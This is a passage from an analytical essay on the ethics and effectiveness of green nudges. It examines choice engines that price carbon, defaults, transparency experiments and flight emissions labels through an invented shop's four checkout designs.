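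It is harder to identify the best behaviour for the climate than for diet. A cafeteria manager can easily tell fruit from cake, but a product's total emissions depend on how the manufacturer made it, how people use it and how soon they replace it. Siipi and Koi think policymakers may still judge better than individual citizens, who sometimes try to live more sustainably and switch to something worse. They therefore see a case for nudging people toward particular actions instead of encouraging them to be green in general. However, a shop with the wrong emissions figure for a kettle could steer every buyer the wrong way.

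Climate policy needs changes that last, whereas even a brief improvement in someone's diet may count as a success. Siipi and Koi found few long-term studies, though one experiment with social comparisons still had a detectable effect after two years. They also mention an estimate that ninety industrial corporations account for nearly two-thirds of carbon emissions, and ask whether policymakers should regulate companies instead of nudging citizens. The estimate doesn't settle the question, because consumers buy much of what such companies produce.

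Siipi and Koi hold that each of these considerations counts unless a stronger one outweighs it in a particular case. Policymakers should list the relevant considerations, check the nudge against them and justify any departure. This procedure can reveal a problem that a designer has overlooked, but it doesn't determine which consideration should take priority.

Schubert's *Green Nudges* (2024, first published in 2017) offers practitioners a shorter set of guidelines. As DesRoches and colleagues summarise them, green nudges should respect autonomy, avoid interfering with people's ability to "self-legislate", and be fair. Fairness depends partly on how a nudge distributes costs between groups and whether it distracts from the institutions that cause environmental problems.

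The point about self-legislation reflects Schubert's worry that nudging undermines people's ability to shape who they are. In a VoxEU column, he expects that most people would happily delegate decisions about basic retirement savings, but he thinks they should decide morally charged questions for themselves, such as whether to donate their organs. Choosing a kettle is closer to the savings case, but whether to fly to a family wedding may be a moral question. By this reasoning, steering is easiest to defend for small purchases, but these are also where it prevents the least harm.

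DesRoches and colleagues object that Schubert's guidelines don't explain how to weigh autonomy and fairness against the harm that a nudge prevents. This omission matters most when the harm could be catastrophic.

### Weighing the harm prevented against the cost to the buyer

DesRoches and colleagues propose what they call the Pro Tanto Model. A pro tanto reason is one that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. They treat harm to third parties as such a reason for intervening, and hold that a green nudge is permissible if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

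- It is effective.
- It is cost-effective.
- Its costs, mainly to the people nudged, do not outweigh the harm it prevents.

They first consider and reject a stricter rule that a nudge must not harm anyone. This rule would forbid a nudge that slightly inconvenienced a few people but averted a catastrophe, and would treat it the same as one that did great harm to many people.

The model treats permissibility as a matter of degree. The best nudges leave nobody worse off, and the next best prevent a catastrophe while leaving the people nudged slightly worse off. A nudge is more objectionable if it leaves them slightly worse off to prevent an ordinary harm, or much worse off to prevent a catastrophe. DesRoches and colleagues give an example of an impermissible nudge, which reduces an ordinary harm by bypassing people's reasoning and treating them disrespectfully. At the other extreme, they suggest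 that nudging may be morally obligatory if it is part of the most cost-effective set of policies for preventing a catastrophe.

The model gives an odd result for design A, the invented shop's plain emissions figure. The figure burdens buyers very little, but if it doesn't change what they buy, the model classes it as ineffective and therefore impermissible. Surely a shop may print an accurate figure that most customers ignore. The effectiveness requirement makes more sense for a government, which should have a reason to intervene and to spend public money.

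Design C's greener delivery probably saves too little carbon dioxide to justify its extra euro. If avoiding a tonne of emissions is worth 100 euros, the delivery would have to save ten kilograms per parcel, which is probably more than a van emits in delivering one kettle. If it saves half a kilogram, the buyer is paying 2,000 euros a tonne. Cleaner city air would add to the benefit, but the shop could probably do more good by steering people toward kettles that use less electricity and cost no more.

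A Kantian would object that this kind of weighing leaves out the wrong done to the person steered. DesRoches and colleagues do count disrespect and violations of autonomy against steering, but they allow large enough benefits to other people to outweigh them. Suppose the shop's made-up sentence moves 100,000 buyers to greener kettles and so prevents $100,000 of damage. If each buyer would have paid at most 50 cents for the truth, the deception costs them at most $50,000 in total, and the weighing would justify the lie. Each buyer can still complain that the shop had no right to lie to them, even to benefit strangers.

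A defender of the model could weigh deception much more heavily as a harm. That would give the right answer here, but only because the defender had already decided that the lie was wrong. The defender could also count the damage to trust, since customers who discover one false claim may stop believing accurate labels. But then whether the shop may lie depends on how likely customers are to find out. It seems better to rule out dishonest methods first, at least outside emergencies, and use the model to compare the honest ones.

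### Choice engines and the price of carbon

Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, suggests that an AI choice engine for car buyers might sort the options into "Good", "Better" and "Best", taking account of future fuel costs that buyers tend to neglect. This would reduce internalities, the costs that people's choices impose on their future selves.

The engine could also account for externalities by adding the social cost of carbon to the cost of each car, either for everyone by default or only for people who ask. At a 2024 workshop, Sunstein urged policymakers, activists and developers to use choice engines in this way, according to The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* (2024).

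Suppose that two cars suit a buyer equally well and that the costs below include fuel.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the buyer | $30,000 | $31,500 |
| Lifetime emissions | 40 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Climate damage at $100 a tonne | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| Cost including damage | $34,000 | $33,000 |

Car B costs the buyer $1,500 more than car A but emits 25 tonnes less carbon. When the recommendation engine includes climate damage, car B is $1,000 cheaper. The two cars tie at a carbon price of $60 a tonne ($1,500 ÷ 25), and at any higher price the engine ranks car B first.

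In *How Should We Value the Future?*, Kemp and Van Doren (2025) argue that setting the social cost of carbon is as much a matter of ethics as of science and economics. Much of the damage lies far in the future, and economists usually give future damage less weight by discounting it at a yearly rate. Suppose a tonne emitted today will cause $400 of damage in fifty years. At a discount rate of 2%, that damage counts as about $149 today, and the engine recommends car B. At 4%, it counts as about $56, and the engine recommends car A.

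Governments also disagree about the social cost of carbon. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which in part directs US federal agencies to stop considering that cost. Sunstein wrote a newspaper column about the order, and AEI's *A Critique of Professor Cass R. Sunstein* (2025) disputes his arguments. Anyone who builds a carbon price into a choice engine is therefore taking a side in a political dispute.

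Sunstein suggests that an engine could show its ranking both with and without externalities. The buyer would then see that car A saves her $1,500 and that car B would spare other people an estimated $2,500 of damage. She might reject the estimate, or accept it and still buy car A because she can't afford car B.

If the engine shows only the adjusted ranking, with car B marked "Best", she will probably assume this means best for her. She may then spend $1,500 for the benefit of strangers without realising it. "Best For You", another label Sunstein mentions, would be false unless she had said she wanted to count the harm to others. The harm principle might justify charging her for the damage, but not misleading her about her own costs. An engine could still put the adjusted ranking first if it also showed which car was cheaper for her.

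In 2024, Sunstein asked ChatGPT to recommend cars in light of the social cost of carbon. It suggested a Tesla Model 3, a Nissan Leaf and a Toyota Prius Prime, but it didn't compare the value of their lower emissions with their prices, though a reader could easily have assumed it had. The answer was therefore no help in deciding whether a cleaner car was worth an extra $1,500. A newer model can do that calculation, but someone still has to choose the price of carbon.

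Sunstein also warns that choice engines may have too little information about individual users, have biases of their own, or serve designers who want to exploit consumers. He suggests legal safeguards, such as restrictions on hidden fees and on options that are clearly worse than the alternatives. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity while reducing both internalities and externalities.

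Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to that paper, argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine comes from its working well, because people may stop overriding it even though every option remains open. If most car buyers relied on one assistant, its maker could shift sales from car A to car B across the whole market by raising the carbon price it uses from $55 to $65.

### Who pays

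Even a nudge whose total benefits exceed its costs can leave many of the people nudged worse off. Home energy reports are a well-studied example. These letters compare a household's energy use with that of its neighbours and offer tips for saving energy. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2016) measured how much people valued them. About 10,000 gas customers in upstate New York received the letters for one winter and were then asked to choose between another winter of letters and cheques for various amounts. Their answers determined what they got, so they had a reason to answer truthfully.

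The average household valued a second year of letters at just under $3, but 34% valued them at zero or less, and some would have given up money to stop them. On average, households valued the letters at 54% of what they saved on energy. The other 46% is the net cost of those savings, which can include buying insulation, spending time adjusting the thermostat, living in colder rooms or feeling guilty.

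When Allcott and Kessler included these costs, the second year of letters still made society better off, but only by 49 cents per household. The usual method, which ignores them, overstated the gain by a factor of six. In a later version of the study, Allcott and Kessler (2019) put the factor at 3.7. They also calculated that choosing recipients by algorithm could double the gain.

If such an algorithm maximises total welfare, it will tend to avoid sending letters to people who hate them, but if it maximises energy savings, it may focus on people who save energy because the letters make them feel guilty.

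The trial provides little evidence about poor households, since participants earned about $94,400 on average, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. The legal scholar Jessica Roberts, whom Siipi and Koi cite, shares Sunstein and Reisch's worry that costly green defaults burden poorer people most.

At Energiedienst's price difference of about 8%, a household with a yearly bill of 1,000 euros would pay an extra 80 euros to stay on the green default. That is 0.4% of an income of 20,000 euros but only 0.08% of an income of 100,000.

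Field evidence from Germany makes this somewhat less worrying. DesRoches and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Micha Kaiser and colleagues, which found green electricity defaults effective among people concerned about climate change. If most customers who stay with the default are concerned, they are at least paying for something they value. But a household can care about the climate and still be unable to spare 80 euros, and the finding doesn't rule out that some unconcerned customers stayed by oversight.

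Siipi and Koi suggest combining such defaults with financial help, such as a lower price for green energy. The invented shop could likewise charge no more for greener delivery than standard delivery. The managers would then pay for the environmental benefit themselves, and a buyer who overlooked the box would not be charged extra.

### Nudges and carbon taxes

Sunstein accepts that economic incentives, such as a carbon tax, are the most efficient way to reduce externalities. A tax of $100 a tonne would charge every buyer of car A $4,000 for the 40 tonnes it emits, bringing its total cost to $34,000, while car B would cost $33,000. A choice engine ranks the cars in the same order, but a buyer who follows it pays $1,500 more for car B than for car A, and one who ignores it pays nothing for car A's emissions. A tax on fuel would also give people a reason to drive less, and the government could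 return the money to poorer households.

With such a tax in place, a choice engine should no longer add the social cost of carbon, because the price would already include it. The engine might still help buyers who overlook their own fuel costs, a mistake that a tax set to match climate damage isn't designed to correct. Sunstein cites an Obama-era estimate that fuel economy standards would bring benefits of $633 billion over fifteen years, including $529 billion from drivers' fuel savings and $49 billion from lower carbon dioxide emissions. Economists disagree about how many buyers neglect these savings on fuel.

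Critics also worry that nudges reduce public support for taxes and regulation. DesRoches and colleagues cite six experiments by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, who found in 2019 that introducing a green energy default reduced support for a carbon tax. The three researchers suggest that nudges give people false hope of solving the problem without considerable cost.

DesRoches and colleagues reply that their model is for judging whether a nudge is permissible, not whether it is the best policy. They add that nudges are cheap, leave people free to choose and can work alongside other measures. A nudge might help people accept a tax they would otherwise oppose.

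The point about permissibility is hasty. If a nudge weakens support for a tax that would cut emissions far more, that is a harm of the nudge, and their own model has to include it. However, the experiments measured support for a policy, not whether governments adopted it, and one shop's delivery default is unlikely to influence climate legislation. If false hope is the cause, designers could also reduce the loss of support by telling people how little the nudge achieves. Using nudges to win support for a tax would again raise the question of manipulation, this time of voters.

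Siipi and Koi make a more modest case for nudging. They suggest that where corporate lobbying slows stricter regulation, nudging citizens may still be worthwhile simply because it is feasible. This argument doesn't hold for any nudge that makes the stricter regulation less likely.

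## Transparency: what to disclose, and whether nudges survive disclosure

A shop that explains how it steers its customers seems to answer the complaint that it tricks them. Critics reply that a nudge stops working once people know about it. Whether they are right depends on what the shop explains, where it explains it, and how the nudge works.

### What a shop can disclose

Researchers use "transparency" for several different things. Bruns and Paunov (2021), in *Why Policymakers Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use*, distinguish eight types. Five kinds of information matter most to a shopper. For design C, the preselected greener delivery, a notice could include any of them:

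- That a nudge is present: "We have preselected greener delivery."
- Its purpose: "We did this to reduce emissions."
- The psychological mechanism: "Many people keep whatever option is already ticked."
- Who benefits: "The extra euro pays for electric vans."
- The data used: "We ticked this box because you have bought greener products before."

For design C, the most useful of these is who benefits, because a buyer can't tell from a checkout page where the euro goes. Design A, the plain emissions figure, needs little explanation, though a buyer might reasonably ask who calculated it. For design B, the shop should say that a green badge means lower emissions than half the products in the category, since buyers may otherwise think the product is good for the environment. For design D, the sentence about other buyers, the shop would have to say how many buyers it counted and over what period.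 If only some visitors see the sentence, the shop should also say how it chose them.

### Announced policies and recognisable nudges

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) contrasts announcing a general policy of nudging with making each nudge recognisable when people encounter it. The invented shop could announce its policy in one line on its help page: "We arrange our pages to encourage greener purchases." That line would cover all four designs, even design D, which has no data behind it. A buyer who read it still wouldn't know which parts of the page the shop designed to influence her.

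Bovens considers a general announcement insufficient, but a sign beside every nudge might make many nudges useless. He therefore requires only that a watchful person be able to detect each nudge. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, quote his aim that everyone can "unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so". In a school cafeteria, for example, a watchful student can notice that the fruit always comes before the cake and guess why.

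Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, classify nudges by whether they change only automatic behaviour or also affect deliberate choice, and by whether the people affected can work out what the designer is trying to achieve and how. This gives four types of nudge. Hansen and Jespersen call a nudge manipulative only when people can't work out its aim and method.

As an example of non-transparent manipulation, Hansen (2013) describes a doctor who uses behavioural science to steer a patient. Suppose the doctor quotes an operation's survival rate instead of its death rate because more patients then agree to it. The patient thinks hard about the decision but can't tell that the doctor chose the wording to influence it. In *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, Hansen later made the definition of a transparent nudge more specific, requiring that people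 be able to infer who designed it, what the designer intended and how it works.

The table applies the grid and Bovens's weaker test to the four designs.

| Design | Place in the grid | What a watchful buyer could detect |
|---|---|---|
| A: emissions figure | Transparent, deliberate choice | The figure and its likely purpose |
| B: green badge | Transparent if the shop states the cut-off, partly automatic | The badge, but not an unstated cut-off |
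| C: preselected delivery | Transparent if the shop explains the tick, mostly automatic | The tick and the price, but not where the euro goes |
| D: with sales records | Transparent if every visitor sees the same sentence, deliberate choice | The sentence, but not why she is seeing it |
| D: with no data | Non-transparent, deliberate choice | The sentence, but not that it has no basis |

Design C is the hardest to classify, because a shop would tick the same box whether it wanted cleaner air or an extra euro.

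Meske and Amojo, in *Ethical Guidelines for the Construction of Digital Nudges*, apply the grid to websites and apps. They would permit a non-transparent nudge on automatic behaviour only if users first receive some explanation and can easily resist the nudge. They rule out non-transparent nudges on deliberate choice. But a nudge that the designer has explained is hardly non-transparent, so their guidelines come close to requiring disclosure in every case.

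### Wording that differs for every shopper

Bovens's test suits a cafeteria because everyone walks past the same shelf. A student who notices where the fruit is placed can tell the others, and anyone who doubts her can go and look, so one observant person can protect hundreds who wouldn't have noticed.

This protection disappears when a language model writes a new sentence for each visitor. A watchful visitor can tell that a remark about other buyers is there to influence her. But she can't tell what other visitors see or why the system chose her sentence, as on any personalised page. Comparing pages with other people may not help, because her exact sentence may never appear again.

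The shop's managers may not be able to tell her. Hansen's definition works best when a designer chose the means and could describe them. If a system has tried thousands of sentences and kept the ones that sold the most low-emission kettles, the managers know which sentences worked but not why, so they have no mechanism to disclose. The visitor would learn from a "written by AI" label where the words came from, but not why the system picked them for her.

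Managers can still disclose the goal they gave the system, the data it uses and the kinds of appeal they have forbidden. They could add a button that shows the page without personalisation, so that visitors can compare the two versions. They could also keep a record of every sentence for outside auditors. The auditors could then search thousands of pages for patterns that no single shopper could find.

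### The critics' dilemma

Bovens observes that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "typically work better in the dark". Critics argue from this that a shop's nudges cannot be both honest and effective, because a nudge that needs secrecy to work is manipulative and stops working once the shop discloses it.

The first half of the dilemma is most convincing to people who define manipulation as hidden influence. Others can accept some of it, since a shop that has to hide its methods presumably expects customers to object. The second half claims more than Bovens does, because he suggests only that telling students why the food is in a new order may make the arrangement less successful. For example, a default that raised sales of greener delivery by 20 percentage points when hidden and 15 when disclosed would still be worth having after disclosure.

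How much of its effect a nudge loses when disclosed probably depends on what people learn about it. Bovens discusses car buyers who add an expensive radio when they buy the car but would never pay the same price for it the next day. When someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent, either by refusing the radio with the car or by deciding it would be worth buying the next day too. Few people would defend the original habit. Learning that a shop pre-ticked a box to reduce emissions is different, because many buyers share that goal.

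Disclosure could also backfire. Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom. A buyer who learns that the shop is steering her might choose standard delivery just to show that she can.

### A disclosed default for climate contributions

Bruns (2019), in *Environmental Policy*, reports an experiment, first published with colleagues in 2018, that tested both possibilities. The researchers gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg ten euros each and asked how much they wanted to give to a climate protection fund. The students kept the rest. The fund bought and retired emission permits from the European Union's carbon market, so that companies could no longer use them.

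Students in the control group typed an amount into an empty box. The others saw a button for giving eight euros and another marked "Different amount", which led to a box where they could type any sum from zero to ten. Some of them also read a notice that the default "might have an influence on your decision", that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, or both.

| Group | Students | Average gift | Gave something | Gave the default of €8 |
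|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 85 | €1.82 | 52% | – |
| Default, no notice | 171 | €2.95 | 71% | 12% |
| Default, influence notice | 162 | €3.04 | 74% | 8% |
| Default, purpose notice | 39 | €2.92 | 72% | 15% |
| Default, both notices | 41 | €2.85 | 66% | 17% |

The default raised the average gift by €1.13, and none of the notices significantly changed that effect. Students prone to reactance did not respond differently to the notices. The notices also did not make students significantly angrier or more likely to see the default as a threat to their freedom.

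The experiment is good evidence that disclosure doesn't eliminate the default's effect, but weaker evidence that it doesn't reduce it. The group averages imply that the influence notice could have lowered gifts by as much as about 55 cents or raised them by as much as 73 cents. A 55-cent drop would be about half of the default's effect. The researchers planned the final sample to have a 79% chance of detecting a difference of €1.15, roughly the default's whole effect, so they could easily have missed a loss of a third of that effect.

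The evidence on the purpose notice is thinner still, because only 39 students read it on its own. When Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues wrote an earlier version of *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, they had data only from the 214 Rotterdam students and called the result for the influence notice inconclusive. They then ran more sessions in Hamburg, but only for the control group, the plain default and the influence notice. The students who read about the purpose were therefore all from Rotterdam, and a smaller share of them considered climate protection important (51%, against 82% in the plain default group). Adjusting for this made the purpose notice look slightly better than the plain default, though the difference was still not significant.

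The default also worked differently from design C. Only about one student in eight gave exactly eight euros when there was no notice. Those who gave a different amount averaged about €3.40, slightly less than the average of about €3.50 among givers in the control group. The overall average rose because more people gave something and some of them accepted the full eight euros, perhaps because they took the default as a hint about what was appropriate. Nobody could give eight euros by overlooking a box, since every student had to press a button. A hint can survive disclosure because people have already seen it and may agree with it. The experiment doesn't show how disclosure would affect a default that depends on people not noticing it.

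### Later experiments taken together

Researchers have since tested disclosed nudges in many other settings. Michaelsen reports in *Transparency and nudging* that the largest group of experiments concerns defaults in choices with real consequences, such as giving to charity or agreeing to extra unpaid work in a study.

A meta-analysis by Bruns and colleagues combined 117 comparisons of transparent and covert nudges from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. For actual choices, transparent nudges did slightly better than covert ones, by 0.12 on a scale close to Cohen's *d* (interval 0.01 to 0.23). Bruns and colleagues call this effect medium-sized, although by the usual convention even 0.2 is small.

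The advantage may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias turned it into a slight disadvantage, indistinguishable from zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. The advantage also came mainly from a mixed category of studies. In several of these, the disclosure asked participants to help the researchers, so it was a request as much as an explanation. The 15 environmental comparisons averaged 0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.07, so the best estimate for green nudges is that disclosure makes almost no difference.

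A disclosed nudge may perform the same as an undisclosed one because the nudge had no effect to begin with. Only studies that also include a group without any nudge can rule this out. When Bruns and colleagues looked at those studies alone, they still found no detectable effect of disclosure.

We can learn little about designs A, B and D from their evidence, because 103 of the 117 comparisons involved defaults. Almost all the experiments were hypothetical or had small stakes, and Bruns and colleagues count only two field studies with real consequences, both about food. Disclosure also did not clearly improve what people thought of the nudge or of whoever was behind it.

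### Defaults given with a reason

A shop can also build the explanation into the default. With a "reason default", the shop preselects an option, explains why, and says who might be better off with another one. In *Beyond Standard Defaults*, Ge and Jiang (2026) tested the idea on green products in three online experiments in China. In their reason default for laundry detergent, they told shoppers that the green product was recommended because it helps protect the environment, but that the regular one was also appropriate for people who didn't make the environment a priority.

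The green detergent cost 22 yuan and the regular one 18. In the third experiment, the green desk lamps and computer mice cost 60 yuan each and the regular ones 50. The table shows how many participants chose the green product.

| Experiment | Participants | No default | Standard default | Reason default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: detergent | 158 | 47.3% | 71.4% | 90.7% |
| 2: detergent | 136 | – | 66.1% | 89.7% |
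| 3: energy-saving desk lamp | 141 | – | 55.7% | 85.9% |
| 3: eco-friendly mouse | 137 | – | 51.4% | 55.1% |

Ge and Jiang list groups of 52, 52 and 54 people for the first experiment, but their percentages and test statistics fit groups of 55, 49 and 54. This slip doesn't affect the conclusion. The reason default clearly outperformed the standard default for the detergent and the lamp, but not for the mouse. Ge and Jiang suggest that an environmental reason is more convincing for products that people already think of as green.

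In the second experiment, people who saw the reason default also suspected less manipulation (an average of 3.02 on a seven-point scale, versus 3.84) and felt less forced (2.72 versus 3.73). Ge and Jiang conclude that lower reactance explains the extra green choices. But participants answered these questions after choosing, so people who had picked the green product may have judged the page more kindly.

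The experiments have other limits. Participants made hypothetical choices and paid nothing. They had to click a box to read the reason, and the survey platform didn't record who did. Ge and Jiang also told them that the green detergent caused no pollution at all, which no real shop could truthfully claim.

It is also unclear what the preselection contributed, because no group read the reason with both options left unticked. The recommendation alone might have produced the same result. If so, the shop could replace design C with an open recommendation and two empty boxes. Another reason to try this is that Bruns found in a later experiment that defaults can lead highly motivated people to contribute less than they would if an amount were simply recommended.

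Reason defaults are meant to help people with unusual priorities recognise when to opt out. According to Ge and Jiang, the psychologists who introduced them in 2023 found this effect in five experiments with 4,210 participants. But with the detergent, fewer people chose the regular product when the message said that it suited shoppers with priorities other than the environment. Perhaps few participants had other priorities when the extra four yuan were hypothetical. Or perhaps an honest-sounding invitation to refuse made the recommendation more persuasive, even to people it suited badly. Ge and Jiang measured environmental attitudes beforehand, so they could check whether the less concerned participants were the ones who opted out, but they report using the measure only to confirm that the groups were similar.

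### Whether disclosure is enough

The evidence undermines the critics' claim that nudges stop working once they are disclosed. But it doesn't show that disclosure makes a nudge acceptable, because a nudge can keep working after people are told about it for bad reasons as well as good ones.

One bad reason a nudge might survive disclosure is that nobody reads the notice. In the climate experiment, the disclosure was a single sentence on the screen where the students made their decision. A real shop may bury the same information in its terms and conditions. *Transparent by choice*, a study of disclosed defaults online, says that transparency in practice means overwhelming people with convoluted legal information. A default explained deep in such a document would keep its full effect, but only because almost nobody would see the explanation.

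Defaults can also work through inertia, even when they are disclosed. A buyer may read that the shop has ticked greener delivery, mildly prefer standard delivery, and leave the box alone because she is in a hurry. She has all the information she needs but still ends up with an option she wouldn't have chosen. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for AI assistants in virtual and augmented reality, argues that transparency protects users against trickery, but that protecting them against pressure requires letting them refuse or reverse what the system does. In design C, the shop could let buyers change the delivery option until the parcel leaves the warehouse, and refund the euro if they switch.

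People can also resist a nudge without knowing about it. A buyer who always takes the cheapest delivery will untick the box without wondering why the shop ticked it. Disclosure matters most for people with weaker preferences, who might leave the box ticked unless something prompts them to think.

Disclosure can itself persuade. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* reports experiments in which people opted out of a default less often when whoever set it volunteered an explanation. The explanation worked better than the same information did when participants imagined finding it themselves. Without a voluntary explanation, people tended to feel deceived and to consider the source less sincere, so part of the effect came from the impression of honesty rather than from the facts disclosed.

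That impression may be deserved, but a shop could also A/B test its notices and keep the one that led the fewest people to opt out, which would make the notice another sales technique. To find out whether a notice informs people, a shop should check whether buyers can afterwards say what the default costs and whom it benefits, and whether those who would rather keep the euro switch to standard delivery.

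### The publicity condition

The safeguard Thaler and Sunstein propose in *Nudge* is a version of the political philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle. It bars a government from adopting any policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public, and they recommend it to private institutions too. Those responsible for a nudge must be able to explain it to the people it affects, but unlike the tests above, the principle doesn't require a notice beside each nudge.

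Hansen and Jespersen consider the publicity principle badly inadequate as protection against manipulation. Thaler and Sunstein themselves illustrate the problem with a government that uses subliminal messages to reduce heavy drinking. The government could announce the policy openly and defend it sincerely, which would satisfy the principle, but viewers still couldn't tell when a message was influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein are inclined to reject such messages anyway, because they are "invisible and thus impossible to monitor". They therefore need a second requirement, close to Bovens's, that people can detect the influence.

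A retailer could apply the publicity principle by asking what it would be willing to print on the product page. Design A passes easily. Managers could defend design B for kettles whose emissions differ widely, but would struggle to explain a green badge on half of all patio heaters. They could defend design C if the euro buys cleaner delivery, but would be embarrassed to admit it if it doesn't. Design D fails if the shop has no sales records. If it has them, the design passes when every visitor sees the same message, but few managers would want to disclose that they show it only to customers who tend to follow the crowd.

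Managers who only imagine defending a design can easily convince themselves that they would succeed, especially when they believe in the cause. The condition is therefore stricter and more useful if the shop publishes its reasons and lets outsiders check them.

For design D, managers would also have to know which sentences they are defending, but they can read only a sample if a language model writes thousands of new ones a day. So they would have to publish the instructions they gave the model, the sales figures behind its claims and the rule that decides who sees which sentence, and withdraw any sentence that doesn't match what they published.

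## When green labels and claims mislead

A shop can be fully transparent about how it steers its customers and still leave them with false beliefs about what they are buying. A green claim can mislead in two ways. It may be false or unsupported, like design D's sentence about other buyers when the shop has no sales data. Or it may be accurate but lead many readers to a false conclusion. Flight emissions labels show how this second problem happens. They work much like design B, the green badge for products with lower emissions than the median of their category.

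### How Google Flights labels emissions

*Turning the Sky Green* (Mao, 2025) reports that Google Flights, a search site for air tickets, has shown estimated emissions per passenger since October 2021. According to Google's *How emissions are estimated*, the site uses airlines' own verified data for those that take part in a voluntary European label. Otherwise, it uses Google's Travel Impact Model, which estimates the emissions from producing and burning the fuel.

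Google compares each flight's estimated emissions with the median for its route and marks them as higher, typical or lower. A flight well below the median may carry a green label such as "-20% emissions". Alix Farr of Travalyst, a non-profit that helped bring these estimates to travel sites, defends the percentages in Skift's *Flight Emissions Data Is Everywhere*. She argues that most people don't know what 52 or 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide means, but can understand that a flight is 20% below average. Emissions can also differ widely within a route. The ICCT, a research organisation that studies transport emissions, found that the cleanest itinerary on a US route emits 22% less than the average one.

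Small differences in estimated emissions are less reliable than large ones. Mukhopadhaya notes in *Contrails are back in Google Flights* that Google Flights flags flights whose estimated emissions differ from the route average by 6% or more, while the median error in the estimate for a single flight is 6.3%. A flight that only just earns a green label may therefore be no cleaner than the route average.

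The estimates also leave out contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft and cause about a third of aviation's warming. Google rates each flight's likely contrail effect as low, medium or high, but users see the rating only if they open the flight's details. Mukhopadhaya compares two flights between Delhi and Bangkok, one with 214 kilograms of emissions and a low contrail rating, the other with 183 kilograms and a medium rating, and recommends the second because fuel use is much easier to predict than contrails. But in the same post, Mukhopadhaya suggests adding 10% for a low rating and 60% for a medium one when combining connecting flights. Applying those percentages to these two flights gives about 235 kilograms for the first and 293 for the second, so the flight with the lower published figure may well warm the climate more.

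### US bookings before and after disclosure

In *Impact of Flight Emissions Information on Consumer Demand*, Lohawala and Teng (2026) used records of US domestic bookings from 2018 to 2022 to study whether such estimates change what people book. Skyscanner became the first major flight-comparison site to show emissions in April 2019, and six others followed over the next three years. Residents of some states relied on these sites much more than residents of others.

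If emissions estimates influence travellers, low-emission flights should gain market share from high-emission flights on the same route when sites introduce the estimates. The gain should be largest in states where those sites are popular. Lohawala and Teng used data on each site's popularity from before it began showing emissions, so travellers who switched to a site because of its estimates could not distort the comparison. They also controlled for fares, layovers and aircraft type.

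Resources for the Future's *New Research Finds That Information on Flight Emissions Changes Booking Behavior* (2026) reports that travellers became about 22% more responsive to emissions after disclosure. A flight with 1% higher emissions attracted about 0.23% less demand before disclosure and about 0.28% less afterwards. Travellers were willing to pay about $33 more than before for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. That comes to about $15 for avoiding all the emissions of the average flight, which emitted 455 kilograms.

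The amount at stake in a typical choice is much smaller. Travalyst's *Aviation* gives the example of a London–New York flight that emits 12% (57 kilograms) less than is typical for the route. At $33 a tonne, that reduction is worth less than two dollars to the traveller.

The study uses real purchases, so it is stronger evidence than a survey would be of whether people act on the estimates. Comparing states removes the effects of events that changed travel in the same way everywhere, but it can't fully remove the effects of the pandemic, which may have changed travel differently in states where the disclosing sites were popular. In Resources, the two economists add that greater demand for cleaner flights doesn't by itself cut aviation emissions in the short run. An airline that loses a few passengers will usually still fly the plane, but a lasting shift in demand could influence which aircraft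 it uses.

### An Irish experiment on choice and understanding

Shier, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *Effects of Emissions Labels on Consumer Choice of Lower-Emission Flights*, tested what people understand as well as what they choose. They randomly assigned 1,000 adults in Ireland to four groups. The first group saw no emissions information, and the second saw emissions in kilograms only. The third also saw a percentage comparing the flight with the route's median. The fourth saw all this and, on the cleanest flight, the number of trees needed to absorb the difference in one day.

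Participants first chose imaginary holidays in Málaga, New York and Santorini on a site modelled on Google Flights. The researchers told them the study was about online shopping, and only 44 people guessed it was about sustainability. In a second task, participants acted as a travel agent for a customer who wanted the trip with the least environmental impact and didn't mind the price. They could choose flights to Lisbon, Istanbul or Tokyo, and a right answer earned them extra entries in a prize draw.

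| Information shown | Chose the cleanest flight for themselves | Found the cleanest trip for the customer | Picked Tokyo for the customer | Average emissions of the customer's trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.3% | 19% | 573 kg |
| Kilograms | 22% | 43.2% | 17% | 455 kg |
| Kilograms and percentage | 26% | 33.4% | 39% | 636 kg |
| Kilograms, percentage and trees | 28% | 41.5% | 37% | 573 kg |

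Labels that gave emissions only in kilograms made no detectable difference to what people chose for themselves, although they raised the share who could find the cleanest trip by more than 40 percentage points. So most of these travellers could use the figures when they had a reason to, but didn't when booking their own holidays. The percentage labels increased choices of the cleanest flight by four percentage points, or six when the trees were added. With the trees, average emissions across the three holidays fell by only 47 kilograms, or 3%, whereas always choosing the cleanest flight would have saved 213 kilograms.

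In the second task, the percentages misled many people. About twice as many chose Tokyo as in the groups without percentages, even though every Tokyo trip emitted more than any trip to the other two cities. The people shown percentages also saw the emissions in kilograms, yet they picked trips averaging 636 kilograms, compared with 455 for people who saw only kilograms. People who saw neither averaged 573, which is close enough to 636 that the difference could be due to chance.

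Among people who chose Lisbon, 71% of those shown percentages found the cleanest flights, compared with 60% of those shown kilograms alone. The percentages may therefore help people compare flights to the same city. But people who chose Lisbon despite the percentages may have been more careful, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

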